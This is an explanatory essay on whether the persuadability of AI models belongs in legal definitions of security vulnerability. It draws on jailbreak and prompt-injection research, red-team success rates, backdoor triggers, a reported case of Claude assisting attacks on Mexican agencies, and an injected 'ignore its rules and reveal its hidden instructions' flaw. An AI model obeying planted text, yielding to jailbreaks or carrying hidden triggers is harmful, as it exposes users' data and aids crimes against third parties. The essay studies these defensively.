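# Should an AI model's persuadability count as a security defect in procurement and liability law?

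## How a model can be talked into harm, and how that differs from a bug or a backdoor

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is persuadable if words alone can get it to do something that its developer, deployer or user has forbidden. A chatbot that normally declines to help with a burglary may help after a long enough argument. An AI office assistant may forward confidential files because an email it was summarising contained an order to do so. In both cases, the software is unchanged since the vendor shipped it.

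Procurement and liability law already have names for products that fail their owners or hurt people: security vulnerability, supply-chain risk, design defect. Lawmakers and courts shaped these categories around machines, chips and conventional programs. Whether a persuadable model fits any of them depends a good deal on what sort of fault persuadability is, and that in turn depends on how a model comes to refuse anything in the first place. (The word "persuade" describes only what goes in and what comes out, words and then a forbidden act. It implies nothing about whether a model has beliefs to change.)

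### How a model learns to refuse

A general model is an AI model that takes instructions in ordinary language and can do many kinds of tasks, from drafting a letter to writing software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a service such as a bank's help desk, and the user types into that service. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

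The developer first trains a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including text the developer doesn't want it to produce. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), describes the usual remedy in its taxonomy of attacks on AI. People write good answers for the network to imitate. Others compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer. The developer then adjusts the first network's weights so that its answers score well with the second. The network learns to refuse at this stage, because the examples include requests for forbidden help and the answers that decline them score well.

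The finished model therefore refuses because its weights make a refusal more likely after certain kinds of request, not because it looks up a list of banned acts. This tendency can err in both directions. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the refusals in training answers from the explanations that follow them, and found that the refusals themselves contributed significantly to models later rejecting harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In the other direction, *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) cites research in which fairly simple changes of wording got past trained refusals.

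Before a payroll system shows a salary, an access rule checks whether the user's account is on a list, and the program stops if it isn't. An employee's plea makes no difference, because the check doesn't use it. A badly written rule may block the wrong people, but it blocks the same people every time, and an engineer can find the line responsible. A model, by contrast, computes each refusal afresh from all the text it is given, including text written by the person who wants it to give way. Chance also affects the result. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that an agent given the same task twice may produce different results. Researchers therefore refer to an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does the forbidden thing.

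A safeguard is any measure meant to stop forbidden behaviour, and it can sit inside the model or around it. Some of the surrounding safeguards are access rules. For example, a deployer can deny an email assistant permission to send anything outside the company. Others only look like access rules. ChatGPT has classifiers, separate programs that screen its answers and block some of them. Like the model, a classifier works by estimating, and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that content got through because the classifier underestimated how serious it was. A safeguard outside the model can therefore still depend on a learned tendency rather than an enforced rule.

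### One stream of text

A deployer's service usually sends a model the deployer's standing instructions (the "system prompt") together with the user's request and any documents or web pages the task involves. The software joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens. It can insert markers to show where each part begins, and developers train models to follow these markers, but nothing guarantees that a model will.

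The reason lies in the model's basic design. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASIDE* that in a conventional model, a token enters the network as the same list of numbers whether it is part of an instruction or part of a document to be summarized. The network has to distinguish the two from context.

This gives two kinds of persuasion, which differ in who does the persuading. In a jailbreak, the model's own user gets it to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party does the persuading through text that the model reads while working for someone else. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) says that people often conflate the two, and some security writers call both of them prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the narrower sense, in which someone other than the user misleads the model.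 The narrower sense is more useful for lawyers, because a user who jailbreaks a chatbot has usually taken part in the wrong, while a user whose assistant obeys a stranger's email has typically done nothing wrong.

Talking a model into harm is more dangerous when the model is an agent, with tools and permissions that let it send messages, move files or buy things. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides the danger into a "source" (a way for an attacker to get text in front of the model) and a "sink" (an ability that does damage in the wrong setting). An attacker needs both, so a deployer can intervene at either, and intervening at the sink does not depend on the model's judgement. For example, if ChatGPT is about to send an outsider something it learned in a conversation, a separate mechanism is meant to detect the transfer and either ask the user to confirm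 it or block it.

### A coding error, a backdoor and a deceived clerk

Security engineers most often compare prompt injection with SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. If a careless programmer builds a web form that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, a visitor can type SQL and the database will run it. The database treats data as an instruction, as a model does when it obeys an email. NIST says that "a similar flaw" underlies both.

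Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in its cause but not in its repair. A programmer cures SQL injection with a parameterised query, which fixes the command in advance and leaves a blank for the visitor's text. The database will not execute anything the visitor types there. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous for this reason. A model only predicts the next token, so it has no boundary between instructions and data for a programmer to restore, and the problem may never have a complete cure. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security jargon, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its powers on behalf of somebody who lacks them. The post advises assuming that the deputy will sometimes be confused and limiting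 what it can do. OpenAI similarly wrote, in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

It remains unclear how much of this is inherent and how much is a design choice. Zverev and colleagues tried building the missing boundary between instructions and data into the network. Their method rotates, by a fixed angle, the list of numbers that represents each token of data, so that the same word reaches the network in a different form in a document than in an order. They then trained six fairly small open models in the ordinary way, with no special safety examples. The study measured how well the models followed a stray instruction placed among their orders and ignored it when it was placed in the data. They scored between 12 and 44 percentage points higher than conventional versions, with little loss of usefulness. Some injections still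 succeeded. The method also assumes that the software knows beforehand which text is data, as an email program does but a general assistant often does not. The SQL comparison also covers only part of persuadability. Even a perfect boundary would do little about jailbreaks, because the persuader there is the user, whose words the model ought to treat as instructions.

A hardware backdoor differs from persuadability in its origin. Somebody designs an undocumented function into a chip or router, hides it, and keeps the means of using it. An investigator who finds it can ask who put it there and for whom. Ordinary persuadability is an unintended side effect of a model's ability to follow plain-language instructions, which is what customers pay for, and vendors discuss it on their websites.

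Models can also carry real backdoors. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a backdoor as a malicious trigger that someone intentionally embeds during training, so that the model misbehaves when given a particular input. NIST warns that businesses often build on models trained by third parties, and that some of those models may be designed to be malicious. A triggered backdoor and a successful jailbreak can look identical from the outside, because in both cases the model receives text and then does something forbidden. The difference is whether someone embedded a trigger during training, which a transcript of the conversation will not show.

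Another comparison is to a clerk whom a customer deceives. OpenAI's example is a customer-service employee who can issue refunds and gift cards. The employer gives the clerk rules, assumes that some customers will lie successfully, and has the computer system cap the refunds. A clerk also has resources that a model lacks. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a January 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, lists a sense of who is asking and what is normal in the job, a reflex to stop when something feels off, and the option of asking the boss. These can still fail, as in the essay's example of a caller who posed as a police officer and talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their employees.

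Schneier and Raghavan judged the models of early 2026 "far more gullible than people". Two months later OpenAI wrote that it expected a maximally intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human would. Neither claim is strong evidence, since the first rests largely on anecdotes and the second is a vendor's forecast. Two other differences between models and people seem better established. The same model may serve all of a deployer's customers at once, unlike a clerk at one counter, so an argument that works in one conversation is worth trying in the rest. A clerk who is duped can also lose the job or end up in court, and the law has long-standing rules about who pays when an employee falls for a trick. A model has no legal obligations, so responsibility for its mistakes has to fall on a person or company connected to it.

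### Five test cases

Readers can use the five cases below to apply each legal category to the same facts. Three cases involve persuadability, and the other two, a planted trigger and a coding error, are included for contrast.

| Case | What happens | Who persuades | Whose rule it breaks | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal help | A user argues a chatbot into helping with a crime against someone else | The user | The developer's | The victim of the crime |
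| Self-harm | A distressed user wears down a chatbot's refusals and comes to harm | The user | The developer's | The user |
| Hijacked agent | Text planted in an email makes an office agent send its user's files to a stranger | The author of the planted text | The user's, and usually the deployer's | The user, and anyone the files concern |
| Planted trigger | The supplier has hidden a phrase that switches the safeguards off | Nobody, in the ordinary sense: the phrase works like a key | The deployer's | The deployer, and whoever the unguarded model harms |
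| Coding error | A flaw in the app around the model exposes stored records | Nobody | The deployer's | The people in the records |

In one well-publicised case, an unknown person used Claude for about a month, starting in December 2025, to attack Mexican government agencies and steal tax and voter information, according to research by the Israeli security firm Gambit Security reported in Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Claude had learned to refuse such requests, but the refusal gave way. According to the account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent, then eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic banned the accounts.

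The word "persuade" fits the self-harm case less well, because the user may simply keep talking, with no thought of defeating a safeguard. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its training was meant to rule out. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced updates for recognising risk that builds up gradually. The self-harm case is awkward for the law because the persuader is also the injured person.

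CAISI has tested a scenario very close to the hijacked agent. Its staff added tasks to a public test suite, including one in which planted text directs an agent to send all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and others involving malicious programs and phishing emails. The agent frequently followed the planted instructions. The model tested dates from October 2024, so the result shows that the scenario is realistic but is weak evidence of how often a current agent would fail. The user in this case has broken no rule and may never learn that the email contained anything odd.

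In the planted-trigger case, the supplier might be the model's original developer or a firm that adapted someone else's model and resold it. Either way, the deployer has bought safeguards that one party can turn off at will. The model might resist every ordinary attempt at persuasion and easily pass a buyer's tests, because the testers do not know the trigger phrase.

As an example of a coding error, suppose a clinic offers patients a chatbot, and a programmer has left out the line that checks whose chat history the app is about to display. One patient opens another's records. The request may never have reached the model, and a model that nobody could talk into anything would not have prevented this. The programmer fixes the error by adding the line and testing it. Some real incidents, though, will involve both kinds of failure. If the same app also contains an agent, the missing check may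 let a planted message reach every patient's file instead of one, and somebody then has to decide which failure caused the loss.

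## How far persuadability can be measured and reduced

If a clinic's app is missing an access check, a programmer can add it and a colleague can confirm the repair in a minute by logging in as one patient and requesting another's records. For persuadability, a tester can only attack the model many times and report how often the attacks succeeded, and that rate depends heavily on the tester's methods. These details matter legally because most of the legal tests depend in some form on how serious the weakness was and whether a safer product was possible.

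### What goes into an attack success rate

A tester needs a list of forbidden tasks, someone or something to attack the model, and a way of judging each result. The largest public test of this kind for agents is a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several developers, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary job, such as checking for urgent emails, and let the contestant write one piece of the material the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign that anything was wrong.

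CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that contestants found at least one successful attack against every model. Across all attempts, including many poor ones, 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants eventually hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. In a court case over Opus 4.5, a vendor could cite 0.5% and an injured customer 35% from the same experiment. Neither figure predicts how often real attacks would succeed, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

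Measured success rates also depend on who or what judges the outcomes. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of hijacking attacks, reported an average success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed rules did. People can disagree about whether an attack worked, too. When a researcher announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that some of the outputs came from another model and the rest contained only general information that was already public.

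An average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. In the hijacking tests that CAISI published in January 2025, the average across five malicious tasks was 57%. But the rate was low for stealing a large amount of the user's data, the task closest to the hijacked-agent case. For jailbreaks, testers sometimes measure how long an expert needs instead of the success rate. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports AISI results in which it took five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content.

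The length of the conversation also changes the result. Cisco (2026), which sells AI security products, compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over several. Their success rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points for one model, and neither type of attack always succeeded more often. Single-message tests are therefore poor evidence about the self-harm case, where the user keeps pressing until the model complies.

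An agent's working environment also affects how often attempts to hijack it succeed. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's figures from February 2026, reported that 200 attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 all failed when it worked in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

The attacker's effort may matter most. CAISI first used known methods to attack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best of them worked 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and AISI then used some of the test tasks to develop new attacks for that model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack worked 81% of the time, although the model had not changed.

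### One try and many

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then n tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, that chance is about 63% over 100 tries and 99% over 500. Cutting p to 0.1% lowers those figures to about 10% and 39%, but an attacker who makes ten times as many tries has about the same chance of success as before.

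The formula also shows that a clean record can't rule out a low success rate. If the true rate were 1.5% per try, 200 independent tries would still all fail about one time in twenty. Opus 4.6's perfect score in the coding environment is good evidence of a low rate there, but it can't establish a rate of zero.

Repeated attacks are seldom independent. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each try had independently had a 57% chance, success would have been practically certain. The formula for independent tries gives too high a figure because the average combines tasks where the outcome is partly luck, so repetition helps the attacker, with tasks where the model refuses nearly every time. Similarly, when Opus 4.6 was attacked through a graphical interface, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th try, while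 the formula gives virtually 100%.

The error can go in the opposite direction if the attacker learns from each failure. Defenders can also learn from failed attacks, and David C advises deployers to log an agent's failed actions and respond to them, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A deployer who blocks a sender after five suspicious messages has reduced n without changing the model. Blocking doesn't help much against an attacker who sends one message to each of 500 companies.

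### From DeepSeek to the models of late 2026

Comparisons between models are more reliable than single figures if every model faces the same attacks. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported on three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The US government had asked for evaluations of Chinese models as part of its AI policy, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. That is a reason to read the press release with care, but presentation is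 unlikely to explain a gap this large.

By July 2026 at least one Chinese developer had narrowed the gap with closed American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. CAISI chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model and task, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system that searches for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as closed American ones. The comparison is slightly uneven, since CAISI tested the American models with their vendors' outer safeguards switched on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

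The most demanding published test of late 2026 comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, set 16 AI agents to work together on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes as they looked for text that would make the target model take an action its user hadn't asked for. The agents had up to 320 tries per scenario. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, they hijacked the following shares of scenarios:

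| Model under attack | Within 150 tries | Within 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 99% | 99% |

These rates probably overstate the danger to a customer. Google switched off the defences that normally surround its Gemini models, and the unwanted actions were mostly harmless ones, which a model may take more readily than an obvious theft. Gemini 4 Argon's own figures also suggest that the attackers were learning. If its chance of giving in had stayed constant after the first 150 tries, the formula predicts that 26% of scenarios would have fallen by the 320th, and 34% did. (With only 100 scenarios, some of that difference could be luck.)

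Weaker Gemini models failed to hijack Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 tries. Fewer than 1% of the attacks that people devised in Gray Swan's competition succeed against recent Gemini models. So a model that looks almost immune to last year's attackers can fail a third of the time against this year's. An attack success rate therefore needs a date, which matters to any buyer who wants to write a maximum rate into a contract.

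No comparable set of figures covers all the leading American models. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, but Kurakin and colleagues did not attack any Claude model.

Published results on jailbreaks are patchier. In December 2025 Davies reported that AISI had broken every leading model it tried, although the time needed for some had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A low jailbreak rate also offers little protection if users can get the same help without a jailbreak. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software with no stated criminal purpose. CAISI and AISI likewise found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot,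 did not stop it from attempting offensive operations.

### Four ways to lower the risk

Training a model to resist persuasion seems to work, but a more capable model is not automatically more resistant. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a test of graduate-level science, but contestants succeeded against Gemini nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability, and Davies similarly attributes the gains against jailbreaks to engineering investment. This training also leads models to refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also wrongly refused more harmless ones.

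Outer filters catch some of what training misses. With Anthropic's safeguards switched on, the success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 tries fell from 78.6% to 57.1%, still more than half. Filters also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that the company tuned Fable's filters conservatively, that they acted in under 5% of sessions, and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. The 5% figure includes sessions in which the filters were right to act, so the share they disrupted by mistake is smaller.

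Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so comparing them can show how much the filters reduce performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about the later 5.1 versions, paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's own results: Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on a coding benchmark because of its cybersecurity filters, although the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity. Fable's filters hand a suspicious request to an older model instead of refusing it. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on that older model. Anthropic reduces the filters' effect on professionals' work by vetting them. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes programmes through which security and biomedical organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

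A deployer can also narrow an agent's permissions. David C passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could summarise it but could not send the stranger any files. This limits what an attacker gains by fooling the model, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool. It produces no wrongful refusals in the usual sense, but it removes some of the convenience people buy agents for. For example, an assistant couldn't rearrange a trip in response to an airline's email until the user stepped in. Permissions are also hard to set perfectly because, as Kurakin and colleagues note, a series of actions that each look harmless can add up to an attack.

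The most drastic measure is to remove a capability, since nobody can persuade a model to use a skill it doesn't have. A developer can attempt this by leaving the relevant material out of the training data. The loss then affects every user. A model that never learned how cyberattacks work is less useful to people who defend networks, and vetting those people can't restore the missing knowledge.

Removal is especially appealing for open-weight models, because anyone who runs one on their own computers can leave out the filters and, as CAISI notes, strip out the trained refusals. Removal may not last, however. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but that others could undo it with further training.

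### Whether the weakness can be removed altogether

David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure because models have no boundary between instructions and data. Training a model to favour the deployer's instructions, or marking which text is data, only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong instructions. Blocking known attacks doesn't solve the problem either, because attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. Jailbreaks are no easier to rule out, since no set of training examples can include everything a user might write. Determined testers have so far defeated the defences of nearly every system they have examined, which is consistent with this account.

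The argument is a good reason to distrust any vendor who promises a rate of zero, but it is not a mathematical proof, and David C puts it as "a good chance" rather than a certainty. It also concerns current model designs. The experiment by Zverev and colleagues, which gave data tokens a different form from instructions, suggests that a design change can remove part of the problem.

Still, some models are weaker than others, and a given accident may have been avoidable. Under the same attack, Gemini 4 Argon gave in about a third as often as GLM-5.3. When an American court requires proof of a reasonable alternative design, the safer version must be feasible but need not be perfect. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. A deployer can therefore be wrong to use one at all.

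The argument is also about the model, which is only one part of a product. In the hijacked-agent case, the deployer could have blocked the agent from sending files to strangers, and the planted email would then have achieved nothing even if it fooled the agent completely. The criminal-help and self-harm cases have no such simple fix when the harm comes from the chatbot's words, because a chatbot has to be able to answer. The result then depends on training, filters and what the model knows.

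## Whether persuadability meets the definition of a security vulnerability

In ordinary speech, a vulnerability is any weak spot, and a model certainly has one if a third of attacks on it succeed. Security standards and statutes define the term more narrowly, mostly as a weakness that someone could exploit. They differ on what has to go wrong as a result, and much of the argument about persuadability depends on that difference.

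### The wording in current use

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international scheme that gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number, so that a vendor and its customers know they are discussing the same one. The organisations that assign the numbers, many of them software vendors, must follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), last revised in August, which define "vulnerability". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018), an international standard known as ISO/IEC 29147, which ISO/IEC confirmed in 2024, opens with a similar definition.

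U.S. federal law has its own definition of a security vulnerability in title 6, section 650 of the U.S. Code, *Definitions* (2024), which applies to the laws governing the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. NIST's online glossary entry *vulnerability* lists 18 definitions from different publications, several of them nearly identical. The table shows three that differ in substance.

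| Source | What the weakness is | What it must lead to |
|---|---|---|
| CVE Program | "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited"; "a set of conditions or behaviors" | harm to "confidentiality, integrity, or availability"; violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy" |
| ISO/IEC | "a behaviour or set of conditions present in a system, product, component, or service" | violation of "an implicit or explicit security policy" |
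| U.S. Code | "any attribute of hardware, software, process, or procedure" | possibly, "the defeat of a security control" |
| NIST, most common version | "weakness in an information system, system security procedures, internal controls, or implementation" | no particular result, if a "threat source" could exploit or trigger it |
| NIST, from the US national security glossary | "a known weakness" in much the same things | "a security incident or a violation of the system's security policy" |
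| NIST, from its guide to engineering secure systems | "a weakness that can be exploited or triggered" | "an adverse effect" |

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who shouldn't have it, integrity means preventing unauthorised changes, and availability means keeping a system running. The U.S. Code defines a security control as a measure that protects an information system, or the information in it, from unauthorised efforts to harm any of these three properties. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability has two halves joined by a semicolon, so it is unclear whether a vulnerability has to satisfy both or only one.

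A contract promising a product free of "vulnerabilities as defined by NIST" would therefore settle very little. (The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has yet another definition, which comes up later with the Union's other product rules.)

### From a weakness to a vulnerability

The argument for calling persuadability a vulnerability has three premises: a persuadable model has a weakness, somebody can exploit the weakness, and exploiting it breaks a security policy.

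None of the definitions in the table requires a programming mistake, so a model can contain a weakness even if, as a vendor might argue, it is meant to follow plain-language instructions. ISO/IEC lists "oversights in design choices" among the causes of vulnerabilities. *Vulnerability*, from CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, includes design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues the types of weakness that lie behind vulnerabilities. A research note in its *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* explains that the catalogue mostly describes insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or, as in AI, data. All five test cases contain a weakness in this sense. The CVE Program also forbids its members to refuse a vulnerability a number solely because the product uses AI.

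Four of the cases easily meet the requirement of an exploiter. Whoever planted the email exploits the hijacked agent, the user exploits the chatbot that gives criminal help, anyone who knows the secret phrase exploits the planted trigger, and any curious patient could exploit the clinic's missing check. It doesn't matter that the attacker uses only words, since the U.S. Code's indicators of a cyber threat already include methods of causing a legitimate user to "unwittingly enable the defeat of a security control". A low success rate doesn't disqualify a flaw either, because these definitions require only that an attacker could succeed.

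The self-harm case has no attacker. Some of NIST's definitions still cover it because they include weaknesses triggered by accident. The CVE definition doesn't mention accidental triggering, but it requires only that a weakness can be exploited, and another user could wear down the same refusals on purpose.

The cases differ on the premise about security policy. The table below gives the most plausible result for each case under three of the approaches.

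| Case | CVE Program and ISO/IEC | U.S. Code | NIST's "adverse effect" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planted trigger | Probably | Yes, if the safeguards protect an information system | Yes |
| Criminal help | Disputed, probably not | Arguable for hacking, no for most other crimes | Yes |
| Self-harm | Probably not | No | Yes |

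The hijacked agent easily qualifies as a vulnerability because a stranger obtains private files. The user may never have written down a rule against sending files to strangers, but the word "implicit" covers rules too obvious to write. The U.S. Code requires a control that the weakness helps to defeat, and the permission settings that keep outsiders away from the files are such a control. The planted email gets around them by using an agent that already has access to the files. The coding error qualifies for the same reason, and it has a conventional entry in the CWE catalogue, under missing authorisation.

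The planted trigger is slightly harder to classify. Members of the CVE Program may, but need not, treat a product as vulnerable if someone has "modified" it to become malicious, for example by adding a backdoor. That provision covers a reseller who tampers with another company's model. If the original developer put the trigger in from the start, nobody has modified the product, so the trigger has to meet the general definition of a vulnerability instead. It probably does, since a hidden way to switch off the safeguards conflicts with any security policy a deployer is likely to have.

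NIST's "adverse effect" version of the definition is broad enough to cover every case, including self-harm. It also covers a model that gives a wrong tax deadline, because that too is a weakness with an adverse effect. This breadth suits engineers who want to consider everything that could go wrong, but it would be less useful in a contract that made the vendor responsible for every vulnerability.

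### Is a rule about content a security policy?

When a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to defeat a burglar alarm, the chatbot breaks its developer's rule about what it may write. But it doesn't reveal private data or give the user access to anyone's account, and the service keeps running for everyone else. Whether this violates a security policy depends on whether the developer's rule counts as one.

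The CVE Program's rules don't settle whether persuadability is a vulnerability. They require a security impact, but their examples of an impact are more access for an attacker, less availability, "or another violation of security policy", which is circular. The program's glossary doesn't define "security policy", and the rules leave hard cases to the judgement of whoever assigns the CVE number.

The best argument for including content rules is that some of them exist to protect computers. When a user got past Claude's refusals in the Mexican hacking case, confidentiality was harmed, and the CVE definition doesn't specify whose confidentiality must be harmed. The U.S. Code supports this reading even more strongly, because it defines a security control as a measure protecting "an information system", which need not be the product's own. Under a literal reading, a trained refusal to help hackers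 is a security control, and persuadability is a software attribute that helps defeat it.

This reading has an odd consequence. The same model, with the same weakness, would have a security vulnerability when a user talked it into helping with a cyberattack but not when a user talked it into helping with a burglary or a poisoning. It also seems to reach too far. A password-guessing program damages the confidentiality of other people's systems, and no one would say that this makes the program itself vulnerable. The CVE rules exclude general-purpose malicious code from counting as a vulnerability, which suggests that the programme is concerned with attacks on products rather than attacks carried out with them. (A chatbot isn't malicious code, so the exclusion supports this only by analogy.)

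The U.S. Code excludes an act that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service" from its definitions of cybersecurity threat and cybersecurity risk. Persuading a chatbot to write a story that its terms of service forbid probably fits that description. But the definition of a security vulnerability doesn't contain this exclusion, and the word "solely" means that the exclusion wouldn't cover a user who went on to steal data.

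The CWE catalogue provides some support for both sides. CWE-1426 describes a product that fails to check whether a model's output fits the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". Content policies are evidently distinct from security policies in this entry, but a product that lets its model break a content policy still counts as having a weakness. A weakness must also have a security impact to be a vulnerability in the CVE sense.

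Vendors can also cite the CVE rule that the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection" normally isn't a vulnerability. If an antivirus program misses a new virus, the miss doesn't get a CVE number, although the operating system flaw that the virus exploited may well get one. Trained refusals and outer filters also rely on estimates that are sometimes wrong. The rule doesn't help the vendor much in the hijacked-agent case, because behind the failed filter is an agent that can send private files to strangers. It helps more in the criminal-help case, where there may be nothing behind the filter except the answer itself.

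The rule has an exception for a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective", but it sets no failure rate at which a technique qualifies. The 94% failure rate that CAISI measured for a jailbroken DeepSeek model might be enough, while the American models' 8% probably wouldn't be.

A vendor's promises may also affect what counts as a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), getting past a detector could count if the product "explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern" and failed to do so. The August 2026 revision dropped that example, but the current rules still list violation of a security policy "or claim" among the matters for judgement. A developer that advertised a chatbot as impossible to jailbreak might therefore turn a content rule into a security claim.

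Some researchers would decide whether something is a vulnerability by looking only at results. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes this outcome-oriented view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through SQL or through a language model. The paper contrasts this with the view that AI vulnerabilities may be special because they exploit both rules that a system has inferred from data and abilities that older accounts of security threats didn't anticipate.

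The outcome view easily covers the hijacked agent, because a leak counts however it was caused. It also explains why the persuader's identity isn't decisive. In November 2026 the security company VulnCheck gave a CVE number to a flaw in REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. According to the record reproduced in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. The user did the persuading, as in a jailbreak, but obtained something confidential.

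But the outcome view, if applied consistently, counts against calling the criminal-help case a vulnerability, because the outcome is a crime rather than a loss of the product's security. That seems the better reading of the CVE and ISO/IEC wording, and the argument is stronger for self-harm. Either product could still be unsafe. A car with bad brakes may have no security vulnerability, and product liability law has its own tests for whether the car is defective.

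### The confused deputy, and weaknesses without a cure

Suppose an office print server can read every file on the network so that it can print any of them. A junior employee who isn't allowed to open the payroll file asks the server to print it. The server checks its own permissions, not the employee's, and prints the file. The employee has used the server's authority to get the file, without stealing a password or breaking into anything.

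The server is a classic confused deputy. The usual fix is to make it check the permissions of the person asking instead of its own. A hijacked email agent fails in much the same way, because the agent can open the user's files and the email's author can't. The fix is harder for a model that can't reliably tell the user's request from the email's text, which is why David C adds the word "inherently".

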